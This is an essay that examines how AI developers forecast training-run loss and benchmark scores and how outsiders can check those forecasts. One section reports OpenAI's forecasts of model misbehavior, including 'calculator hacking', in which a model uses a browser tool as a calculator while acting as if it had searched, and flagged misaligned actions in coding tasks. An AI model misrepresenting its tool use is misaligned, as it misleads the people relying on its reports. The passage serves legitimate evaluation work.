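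Outsiders could instead try to make their own forecast. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to predict a run's final loss from its full configuration, including the model's dimensions, the amount of data, the learning rate and the batch size. They used 3,225 runs from two open projects, all with models of at most 430 million parameters. On larger models, trained with up to ten times the compute of any run in that set, the language model's predictions had 20 to 40 percent less error than those from a Chinchilla law.

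DeepSeek publishes most of the inputs such a predictor needs. But V4-Pro is far beyond the range Zhang and colleagues tested, and they say their predictor probably cannot extrapolate to a new architecture or dataset. An outsider would need the logs and final losses of smaller V4 models.

The lack of published forecasts for Gemini and V4 is not evidence that Google or DeepSeek forecast badly. Google's remark about prediction suggests that it made forecasts it did not publish, and these may have been accurate. It is unclear whether DeepSeek made a forecast for V4.

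## OpenAI after GPT-4: a pledge and a chart without numbers

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI wrote that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins". Its forecasts for GPT-4 had covered only loss and one coding benchmark, and OpenAI did not claim to have made them before training began.

OpenAI did not promise to publish the register. A private register would satisfy the wording of its pledge, but outsiders would learn of it only if OpenAI later published a forecast alongside the result.

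### What OpenAI has published since

A search for such a register, or for any forecast of a model's capabilities set beside its result, found none in these OpenAI documents:

- *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the launch post for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering)
- *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper on o1 and its successor, o3
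- *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a research post
- *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that post
- *Safety overview* (2026), a summary for the release of GPT-6 Astra
- the first eight chapters of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which run from training data to alignment

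The system cards for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are not on this list, so OpenAI may have published a forecast there.

In its 2025 paper, OpenAI reports ratings on CodeForces, a site for programming contests, of 1673 for o1 and 2724 for an early version of o3. OpenAI attributes the gain to further reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful approaches more likely. But it doesn't give the compute for either model or the rating it had expected, so readers can't compare the result with a forecast.

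### Forecasts of misbehavior

The two 2026 documents on simulated deployment forecast how often a finished model will misbehave once people use it, rather than the results of a training run. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counts the replies that show each kind of misbehavior, and their share of all replies is the forecast. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations with the new model.

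OpenAI tested this on 20 kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4. The post calls these forecasts pre-registered. Williams and colleagues say more precisely that they froze the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but that the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release. The results therefore already existed when the forecasts were frozen, and readers have to trust that nobody had looked at them.

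The paper reports three registered hypotheses:

1. The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stayed the same as for the previous model. The results did not support this. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average.
2. They would be more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The simulation won on 6 of 9 comparable categories, and the average difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).
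3. No new kind of misaligned behavior would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 conversations. An audit found none.

OpenAI's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates (on a logarithmic scale) for three models. Some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others, so copying the previous model's rates would also get most of that pattern right. The first hypothesis is therefore a more informative test than the correlation.

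They point out that the simulation beat a baseline that predicts no change on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But they could identify those categories only after seeing the results, and such a baseline is bound to do badly on them. The simulation beat it on only three of the other nine.

Even so, these forecasts are much easier to judge than those for GPT-4, because the paper gives numerical errors, naive baselines and a hypothesis that failed. But they don't fulfil the 2023 pledge, because the method needs a trained model and so cannot predict what a planned run will produce.

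The GPT-6 Astra card applies the method to coding tasks inside OpenAI. In 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned actions, compared with 73 for its predecessor, a 53 percent reduction. The chapter doesn't give a matching count from Astra's real use, so this forecast can't yet be compared with a result.

### The o1 chart

OpenAI's launch post for o1, dated 12 September 2024, includes two scatter plots of the model's accuracy on AIME, a 15-problem mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, with one attempt per problem. In the left plot, accuracy rises with the compute used in training. In the right plot, it rises with test-time compute, which the model uses while working out its answers. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. The GPT-4 charts had at least given compute as a fraction of GPT-4's.

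The caption reads "o1 performance smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute". This describes a trend in measured results, and OpenAI does not say it had predicted any of them. It also does not say whether the training points are separate runs or stages of a single run. Anyone extending the line would need to know, because a longer run and a new, larger one may behave differently.

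Even without numbers, the chart shows that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by about the same factor, because the points lie close to a straight line and the compute axis is logarithmic. If gaining 10 percentage points takes ten times the compute, gaining 20 takes a hundred times. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that such a line makes progress look better than it is, since readers are more used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, where a straight line represents exponential growth.

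The essay also compares the test-time plot with brute force, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and keeps the best one. Brute force gives a similar straight line between about 20 and 80 percent. The author guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but the chart offers little evidence either way.

A chart of o3's results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, gives the cost per task on its horizontal axis. These figures are the basis for the essay's calculation that the most expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 to solve a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. Without numbers, the chart would have shown only that o3 scored much higher.

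### Ord's reconstruction

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, recovered part of the missing scale in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). His argument has four steps:

1. Both plots cover almost exactly two orders of magnitude of compute, a factor of 100.
2. Over that range, extra test-time compute raises accuracy from roughly 20 to 80 percent.
3. Extra reinforcement-learning compute raises it only from about 33 to 66 percent, so the slope is about half as steep.
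4. Training compute therefore needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more.

Ord does not explain how he found the scale in the first step. He may have used tick marks, which bunch together before each power of ten on a logarithmic axis and so show the factors of ten even without numbers. A later version of his essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), includes a copy of the chart with relative numbers, which he says confirms the range. He cites this copy only as "OpenAI (2025)", and his reference list has two OpenAI documents from that year, so a reader cannot easily trace it.

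The fourth step implies that if accuracy rises by s points for each tenfold increase in training compute and by 2s points for each tenfold increase in test-time compute, then multiplying training compute by R raises accuracy as much as multiplying test-time compute by √R. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning therefore raises accuracy as much as using 10 times as much at test time.

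The rule is approximate. Ord's readings give 16.5 points per tenfold increase in training compute and 30 per tenfold increase in test-time compute, a ratio of 0.55 instead of 0.5. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 4,300 times as much training compute, less than half of Ord's figure. The test-time reading may also be slightly too high, since OpenAI's table gives o1 74.4 percent on the 2024 exam.

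Ord checks the slope against a chart from the o3 launch video, which uses a different version of AIME. In that chart, accuracy rises from about 26 to 88 percent as training compute grows by four orders of magnitude. That is 15.5 percentage points per tenfold increase, close to the o1 slope. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 7,400 times as much training compute.

Ord also compares how many tokens the models use. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, so under the rule o3 should match o1 with about a third of the tokens (√10 ≈ 3.2), and he finds that it does. GPT-5 needs about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks. This would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but Ord infers that increase from the rule, so the comparison can't test the rule.

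A small error in the slope has a larger effect when Ord extends the argument. He estimates that a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute, would take 1,000 times more test-time compute. His rule squares that figure, so the same jump would take a million times more reinforcement learning. With a slope ratio of 0.55, it would take about 285,000 times more. Either increase is far out of reach for a developer already spending heavily on reinforcement learning, so his broad conclusion holds, but the million is only a rough estimate.

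### What the training axis measures

The reconstruction depends on what OpenAI counted as training compute. Reasoning models undergo pre-training and then reinforcement learning, and an axis could show the compute for both stages or only for reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI concludes that the axis of the o3 chart most likely shows only the compute used for reasoning training. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has one ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scores around 25 percent. If the axis showed total compute, that version would be a tiny model by current standards and very unlikely to score that high, since GPT-4o, a full-sized model without reasoning training, solved only 12 percent of the 2024 exam. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 on barely pre-trained models, which would make little sense.

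I find this convincing, but it is an inference, because the presenters in the video explained nothing beyond what the chart shows. Epoch AI adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures the training compute of reasoning models.

The choice of axis greatly changes the apparent slope. Suppose, as in one of Ord's examples, that reinforcement learning took 1 percent as much compute as pre-training for o1 and 10 percent for o3. The two models are then a factor of ten apart on an axis of reinforcement learning compute, but 9 percent apart on an axis of total compute, where the same gain in accuracy appears to take almost no extra compute.

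### What the missing numbers prevent

A reader needs at least a relative scale to calculate how much accuracy improves each time compute doubles. The table shows what that improvement would be for different widths of the axis, given the rise from 33 to 66 percent that Ord reads from the training plot.

| Range of the axis | Points gained per doubling | Extra compute to go from 66% to 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
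| 10 times | 9.9 | 2.7 times |
| 100 times (Ord's reading) | 5.0 | 7 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.5 | 50 times |

With the relative scale, outsiders could also have turned the trend into a forecast. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a model trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 should score about 82 percent, up from o1's 66. The o3 chart ends at about 88 percent, but on a different version of the exam, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. OpenAI could have published such a forecast for o3 in September 2024, putting it on the public record months before the result.

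OpenAI gives no reason for leaving out the numbers. In the same post, it cites competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's raw reasoning from users, and it may have had the same concern here. But if the labelled copy that Ord reproduces is genuine, OpenAI released the relative scale the following year, which suggests that the scale was not very sensitive.

Estimating the cost of further progress requires knowing how much compute o1's reinforcement learning used, which neither Ord nor Epoch AI could recover. Epoch AI looked for clues in three other reasoning models whose developers disclosed more. The next table shows what another hundredfold increase in compute would cost if o1's reinforcement learning had used as much as each of those models' did. The costs are calculated at the rate implied by Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, about $1 million for 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

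| If o1 matched | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Cost of 100 times more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10^20 | Under $17,000 |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10^23 | About $17 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10^23 | About $100 million |

The first row is probably far too low. Microsoft and Nvidia first trained their models on worked solutions, many of them written by other reasoning models, so they may have needed much less reinforcement learning than OpenAI did. Epoch AI considers R1 the more useful comparison because its scores were close to o1's, but notes that the two models probably differ in size and efficiency.

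The absolute scale of reinforcement learning also determines how long developers can make progress by expanding it without greatly increasing total training compute. A tenfold increase adds little to the total while reinforcement learning uses much less compute than pretraining, but multiplies the total by 5.5 once the two stages use equal amounts. Ord believes xAI had reached this point by July 2025, based on a chart in its Grok 4 launch video that showed the two kinds of compute side by side.

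If o1's reinforcement learning took 20 percent as much compute as its pre-training, as Epoch AI estimates for R1, the two stages would be equal after less than one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. If the share was under 0.01 percent, as it was for Phi-4-reasoning, it would take more than four tenfold increases.

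## Marin and OLMo: forecasts published with their data

Marin is an open project for building language models. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit. Marin documents its experiments, including its mistakes, as public issues on GitHub. According to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026), the team also registers a forecast before big runs and shows their progress live. Outsiders can therefore see much of what OpenAI and Meta asked them to take on trust.

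### The Delphi suite

In May 2026 Marin published Delphi, a family of models that it trained to fit and test a scaling law. The runs range from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. They all follow one written recipe that turns a compute budget into a full set of training settings, which limits the room to choose the large run's settings after the fact.

For example, the recipe multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, with 628 billion tokens, this factor alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth. The training algorithm also holds the overall size of most weight matrices constant. That removes the need for weight decay, a setting that developers otherwise have to tune.

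At each smaller compute budget, Marin trained models of several sizes, as Meta did for Llama 3. It trained one model with 6.7 billion parameters on only 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter, while the largest Delphi model, with 25 billion parameters, used 25 tokens per parameter. Unbalanced runs like the 6.7-billion-parameter one provide the points on the sides of the IsoFLOP curve.

Marin reports that its pre-registered forecast of the largest run's final loss was within 0.2 percent, "using 300× less compute than the training run itself". The 300× figure could refer to all the small runs together or only the largest of them. The second reading is more likely because Marin lists its compute-optimal models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP as held out, and there are Delphi models at 3 × 10^20, which is 333 times less than the largest run. If that was the top of the fitted range, the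 small runs together must have used more than 1/300 of the largest run's compute, since ten runs at the top budget would use 3 percent of it.

The two smaller held-out budgets are about 3 and 33 times the largest budget presumably used in the fit, so a reader can see whether the error grows as the forecast extends further. Marin also repeated held-out runs from different random starting states, which helps a reader judge whether an accurate forecast was due to luck.

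Marin has released its trained models, training code, scripts that rebuild the training data from public sources, and the data behind every chart in its blog post. Each row of the chart data links to the training log. An outsider can leave out some runs or try a different formula and see how far the forecast moves, which isn't possible with GPT-4's chart.

The evidence for the forecast's date is weaker. In its description of the models, Marin calls the forecast pre-registered but does not say when or where it recorded the forecast, or whether it revised the forecast before the run. The description also includes the error but not the predicted and actual losses.

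### What a miss of 0.2 percent means

Suppose a developer forecasts a loss of 2.25 and the actual loss is 0.2 percent higher, a miss of 0.0045. If the irreducible loss is 1.7, scaling can reduce only the remaining 0.55, and the miss is 0.8 percent of that.

Another way to judge the miss is by how much more compute the run would have needed to reach the forecast. The table assumes that the reducible part shrinks as C^(-0.1), the exponent in the invented law used earlier. It includes a miss of 1 percent because Marin reports that figure for later runs.

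| Assumed irreducible loss | 0.2% miss, share of reducible part | Extra compute needed | 1% miss, share of reducible part | Extra compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.6% | 6% | 3.0% | 34% |
| 1.7 | 0.8% | 8% | 4.1% | 49% |
| 1.9 | 1.3% | 14% | 6.4% | 86% |

A miss of 0.2 percent is small by any of these measures, but a miss of 1 percent in the middle row is equivalent to misjudging the compute by half.

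The result also compares well with a naive forecast of no improvement. Under the same assumptions, with an irreducible loss of 1.7, a model trained with 333 times less compute would have a loss of 2.68. The naive forecast would therefore miss by 19 percent, while the scaling law would predict all but about 1 percent of the improvement.

### Two mixture-of-experts runs

Marin next applied its approach to mixture-of-experts models. The first has 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active. Marin trained it on 1 trillion tokens, using about 10^23 FLOP. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the model's final loss was within 1 percent of the pre-registered value.

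Liang (2026), *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the registered forecast as a loss of 2.252. Backlist, a site that collects posts from X, has a shortened copy of this May 2026 post. Backlist's summary says the run "beat" the forecast, but the copied text breaks off before the final value. If Hall's 1 percent refers to the same measure, the final loss was between 2.23 and 2.27. Marin's public record of the run, GitHub issue 4697, would be a better source for both numbers.

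The second model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters, of which only 2 billion are active. Marin trained it on 10 trillion tokens, using about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Dial reports that both runs finished within 1 percent of their loss targets and that neither had sudden spikes in loss. The two losses are not directly comparable, because Snowball's training data contained more code, which is easier to predict than prose. Snowball was also the less controlled test, because Marin changed the data mix and lengthened the texts during the run.

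Hall overstates Delphi's results by describing its scaling laws as able to predict the performance of models "300x larger within 0.2%". The ratio refers to compute, not model size, and 0.2 percent was the error of one forecast rather than a typical error. For the two later runs, Marin says only that the forecasts were within 1 percent. Their errors may have been much smaller, but neither Hall nor Dial gives exact figures.

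Marin 32B, the project's most difficult earlier run, does not count towards this record because Hall's account of it mentions no forecast. Hall recalls that the team launched this conventional 32-billion-parameter model without carefully choosing its hyperparameters. Its loss spiked, and the team had to change the architecture partway through. Marin's successful forecasts thus come from a period when the project had already learned how to keep its runs stable. Marin 32B was also a bigger run than Snowball, which used about a tenth of the compute and still beat it on Marin 32B's original benchmarks, according to *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026).

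### The 535-billion-parameter run

In August 2026 Marin started training a much larger model, with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. With 18 trillion training tokens, C = 6ND gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 25 times as much as for the largest Delphi model. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the team used runs 300 times smaller to publicly predict the finished model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on text from many sources. The forecast is in a comment on the run's GitHub page. Hall lists the small runs needed "to register our predictions" among the work before the launch, and outsiders can use the comment's time stamp to check the order of events.

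This is much closer to what OpenAI promised in 2023 than anything in the OpenAI documents discussed above. Open Athena's announcement came three months before training was due to end, so a large forecasting error would have been embarrassing and hard to conceal.

Open Athena calls the forecast a lower bound on performance, because the team intended to keep improving the model during the run. The team did change the data mix, the length of the texts and the way it divided the work among chips. A final score worse than the forecast would count against it, but if the score is better, readers cannot easily tell whether the scaling law underestimated performance or the changes helped. Marin could reduce this problem by publishing a dated estimate of each change's effect before making it.

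Training ended on 5 November 2026. A search found no published comparison between the final Paloma score and the forecast.

Hall wrote in early September that the run was "lining up with our predictions". Agreement at that stage is encouraging, but a forecast revised partway through a run would be an easier test. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* applies this easier kind of test to a set of completed runs. For each run, it fits a curve to the first part of the loss on mathematical text, then predicts the final loss. OpenAI says it used no such partial results in its GPT-4 forecast.

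### Faults that small runs can miss

A scaling law predicts the loss of a run in which nothing goes wrong. Dial describes several faults that Marin found while preparing the 535-billion-parameter run. Faults like these could make a forecast fail even if the fitted curve were right.

Without a penalty that keeps the model's raw output values from growing too large, the loss diverged when a model trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal. Compute-optimal runs did not show this problem, so a developer who had fitted a law only to those runs would have had no warning. The 535-billion-parameter model was at risk because its plan called for almost 800 tokens per active parameter, compared with 25 for the largest Delphi model.

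Another was a sensitivity to the learning rate of the token embedding. In a small test model, the largest spike in the embedding's gradient (the signal that determines each training step) was about 6 times the median. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 1.2 increased this ratio to about 60, and raising it by a factor of 1.4 increased the ratio to about 700. The original setting had looked fine but left little margin for error. Marin solved the problem by training the embedding with a different method.

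A third, rarer fault was a numerical error on Nvidia's chips that made the size of the model's output layer collapse. It occurred at about one step in 10,000, in about one run in ten, so a developer could complete a short series of small runs without seeing it.

Marin also publishes its rule for the learning rate of these models. For the part of the model trained with a standard algorithm, the rule is:

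learning rate = 0.087571 · T^(-0.3461) · H^(-0.3448) · √B

T is the number of training tokens, H is the model's width and B is the number of tokens per step. Rounding matters much less here than in Meta's formula for training tokens. Changing the exponent of T by half a unit in its last digit would alter the learning rate for 18 trillion tokens by only about 0.15 percent.

### Delphi's benchmark forecasts

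Marin also used Delphi to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, with a two-step method similar to the one Meta used for Llama 3. The first step predicts a "soft" measure from compute. For multiple-choice questions, the measure is the log-probability of each option. For coding and mathematics, where the model must write an answer, it is bits per byte, a form of loss that does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens.

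Marin had to use an external pool of models to fit the S-shaped curve that turns the soft measure into a score. Marin says that below about 10^21 FLOP, Delphi's scores stay near chance even while the soft measures improve. If the fitted runs ended at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, none of them could show where the scores begin to rise. Like Meta's use of Llama 2, this approach assumes that the same curve holds across model families.

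The assumption is safer for MMLU than for HumanEval, where a model can write correct code that differs from the reference solution. In its description of the suite, Marin does not report how accurate any of the three forecasts was, so the 0.2 percent figure applies only to loss.

### OLMo's model ladder

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that develops the open OLMo models, has reported the size of the errors in benchmark forecasts. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast the scores of two models: a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens.

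Their "ladder" consists of small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four amounts of data, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The target models were trained on about 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, far beyond the compute-optimal amount. A law based on compute alone would have predicted the same loss for them as for larger models trained on less data with the same compute. The first step of the two-step forecast therefore predicts the loss on the correct answers from both model size and amount of data.

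The whole ladder used about 1 percent of the targets' compute. Its largest run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP by the approximation C = 6ND, so the extrapolation ratios are about 80 for the smaller target and 190 for the larger.

On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. On four others, the first version of the paper reports an average error of 6.9 points. Errors tended to be larger on benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more from one checkpoint to the next. A developer could measure this fluctuation on small models and say in advance which forecasts deserve less confidence.

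The paper scores each question by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the text of each possible answer, instead of asking it to name a letter. Small models can beat chance more easily this way, so the ladder could supply the second curve without outside models. But these scores can differ from the headline scores of finished models, which often come from the letter format.

The paper came out shortly after the two target models, so outsiders could not see the forecasts before the results. It improves on Meta's report by including the benchmarks that went badly.

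### Learning from other developers' models

An observational scaling law goes further than borrowing one curve. It uses the published scores of many existing models, so the forecaster may not need to train any. Its central hypothesis is that a few underlying abilities, such as language understanding, reasoning and coding, explain most differences between benchmark scores. Within a family of models, each ability is assumed to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

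ability = θ·log(C) + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The relation between ability and a given benchmark is assumed to be the same for all families, so a small model from one developer and a much larger but less efficient one from another can provide points on the same curve.

Using existing public models gives the forecaster data on the steep part of the curve, which a developer's own small models may not reach. But a good fit to existing models is not an advance forecast, and the public record contains only models that somebody chose to release and test. The forecaster also has to know how efficient a planned model's family will be, which is hard for a new architecture.

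Testing such a law on later models is a better check. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fits curves to earlier generations of models and evaluates them on later ones, using about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones. Its curves estimate the best scores attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute, rather than the average. They are useful for choosing a budget but are weaker forecasts of any single run. A model scoring well below the curve doesn't necessarily show that the curve is wrong, because the developer may have used its compute badly.

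### Why these forecasts are easier than those at the frontier

The open projects used much less compute than the largest commercial runs.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Llama 3's largest model used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest Delphi model | 10^23 | 380 times more |
| OLMo, 13 billion parameters | 3.9 × 10^23 | 97 times more |
| Marin, 535 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10^24 | 15 times more |

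An extrapolation ratio of 333 also takes less compute to achieve at Delphi's scale. For Llama 3's flagship model, the same ratio would have required small runs of about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, each slightly larger than Delphi's largest run. Meta's small runs stopped at 10^22 FLOP, so its extrapolation ratio was more than ten times as large.

Marin also designed its models partly to be predictable. Dial writes that a pre-registered forecast is meaningful only if the team puts effort into tuning it and launches with an architecture that it trusts to scale. The team was reluctant to depart from its two earlier mixture-of-experts designs because it had evidence that they were stable. A company that adopts a new architecture, training algorithm and data mix all at once cannot rely on such evidence, so missing its forecast by more than Marin did would not necessarily mean that it was worse at forecasting.

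Open projects also choose what to forecast. Marin's headline results are about loss, which is easier to predict than most benchmark scores, and its announcement of the 535-billion-parameter run gives a target for only one benchmark. Unlike closed projects, Marin makes its experiments public while they are under way, so if it registered a forecast on GitHub and left it out of a later blog post, an outsider could still find it.

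## What outsiders can check

The table compares six forecasts on seven points. "Partly" means that readers can roughly reconstruct the information from a chart, or that the developer published only some of it. Gemini, DeepSeek-V4 and o1 are missing because I found no published forecast of their results.

| Forecast | Provable date | Fitted runs | Compute | Test set | Weights | Full list of targets | Numerical error |
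| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, loss | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| GPT-4, coding | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Llama 3, ARC Challenge | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| OLMo, eight benchmarks | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delphi, loss | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marin 535B, loss on Paloma | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | None found |

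Only the forecast for Marin's largest run has a provable date, because Marin posted it as a comment on GitHub, which another company runs. GitHub shows when someone has edited a comment and normally keeps the earlier versions, so readers can also see whether the forecast changed.

The targets column is the least certain. The OLMo paper reports four benchmarks that it forecast badly, which suggests that it left no targets out, but only a list of targets recorded before the results were known could prove this.

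### Recovering data from a chart

A chart published as a vector graphic stores the position and color of every point, which an outsider can turn back into numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for the scaling law that DeepMind published with Chinchilla in 2022. DeepMind had trained over 400 models and fitted the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Czech and colleagues later applied the same formula to Meta's small runs.

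DeepMind's chart showed each run's size and compute by position and its loss by color. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 points from it. The color scale had 256 shades, so they could read the loss only to within about 0.01. The axis for model size had no tick marks, so they had to assume each label was centered on its value. They left out five runs that had very little data for their size and fitted the formula badly, then checked that including them did not change the main conclusions.

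They fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 points and got different constants. The last column of the table gives each version's result for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Version | E | A | α | B | β | Predicted loss of Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.937 |
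| DeepMind, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.921 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.974 |

The refit was closer than the printed law on 90 percent of the runs. Most of the difference came from rounding in the printed constants. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values in comments DeepMind had left in the paper's source file. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term about 13 percent too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. For Chinchilla, rounding changes the predicted loss by 0.016, or 0.8 percent, which is four times the error Marin reported for Delphi.

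The rest of the difference arose because DeepMind's optimizer, the program that searches for the best constants, stopped too early. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed that the team had averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them up, and that the change of scale triggered the rule that ends the search when further steps no longer seem to help.

DeepMind also reported a very narrow interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent describing how fast model size should grow with compute. From the recovered points, Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times wider. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so matching DeepMind's precision would take about 2,500 times as many runs as they had recovered. They conclude that DeepMind would have needed over 600,000 experiments, when it probably ran fewer than 500. Using their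 unrounded ratio of about 46 gives around 508,000, still about a thousand times too many. The early stop also explains the narrow interval. DeepMind had repeated its fit on random resamples of the runs, and because each fit barely moved from its starting values, the results were nearly the same.

The faulty law did not harm Chinchilla. It implied a ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used 20, in line with its two other methods and with the later refit. The published formula did mislead people who relied on it. The outsider who tried to forecast GPT-4 predicted a loss of 1.87, the value the printed constants give for 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. The refit gives 1.93 for the same inputs.

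At 10^26 FLOP, even the corrected law is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The best model size varies about threefold across that range.

This kind of check depends on what the developer chose to plot. Czech and colleagues could reproduce Meta's token forecast because its chart gave compute in FLOP, which OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 and o1 did not. A chart file also contains no trace of runs the developer dropped before drawing the chart.

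### Refitting the curve

An outsider who has the runs still has to decide how to fit a scaling law to them. Li and colleagues tested how much these decisions matter by refitting three sets of runs: the recovered Chinchilla points, another team's runs, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They changed one decision at a time and mostly looked at the model size and amount of data that the fitted law recommended.

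| Decision | What they tried | Effect on the fitted law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | One value for every model instead of the best for each | Large |
| Range of sizes | Only models up to about 100 million parameters | Major shift in the recommended tokens per parameter |
| Balance of size and data | Only runs with at most 18, or at least 22, tokens per parameter | Above 10^22 FLOP, the recommendation stays below 18 or above 22 |
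| Counting parameters | Leaving out the embeddings | Substantial for the other team's runs, and growing with scale |
| Counting compute | C = 6ND instead of a detailed count | None visible |

The third row shows a risk of planning small runs around the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. If all the runs are on one side of the true optimum, the scaling law fitted to them tends to give an optimal ratio on that side too.

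A checker also has to choose where the optimizer starts its search. On the recovered Chinchilla points, Li and colleagues got almost exactly DeepMind's published law when they started from DeepMind's published constants. When they tried 4,500 starting points, they found a law that fitted the same data better. A checker who starts from the developer's constants can therefore reproduce the developer's law even when another law fits better.

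Li and colleagues propose a checklist for papers on scaling laws. It covers four stages:

- **The formula:** which quantities it relates, and what it assumes about them.
- **Training:** how many models the researchers trained, at which sizes, on how much data, and how they chose the hyperparameters.
- **Data collection:** which checkpoints they measured, on which test, and whether they adjusted the results.
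- **Fitting:** the optimizer, its starting values, any runs they dropped, and how they tested the law.

Few papers would pass the checklist. Li and colleagues write that only 19 of 42 papers had analysis code available, although their summary gives the figure as 19 of all 51 papers surveyed. They mark Llama 3's scaling law as validated but list no fitting method, code, checkpoints from the small runs or measured scores for it. The checklist would make a forecast much easier to repeat, but it does not cover when the researchers made the forecast or how many others they made. Researchers could therefore complete every item and still report only their best result.

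*ScAn-Bench* (September 2026) compares methods in a more controlled way. It is based on about 1,000 training runs of language models with 16 million to 1 billion parameters, and a similar number for models that match images with text. A predictor trained on checkpoints from these runs lets researchers estimate how a new run would turn out without carrying it out. A hundred estimates for language models take 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the real runs would take about 3,500 hours on a specialized chip.

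The developers used these predictors to test four ways of choosing small runs and two formulas for loss, extrapolating by a factor of 20 in compute. No combination was best for both kinds of model. For language models, DeepMind's formula with five constants was more accurate when the small runs followed a fixed grid, but a simpler power law was more accurate when a search program picked each run based on the earlier ones.

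Across all the combinations, DeepMind's formula was better at predicting loss. It was much less reliable at recommending a model size, because quite different sets of constants can produce nearly the same losses. Outsiders therefore have more reason to trust a refit's prediction of loss than its recommendation of model size. For the same reason, the shifts that Li and colleagues found may overstate how much a forecast of loss would change.

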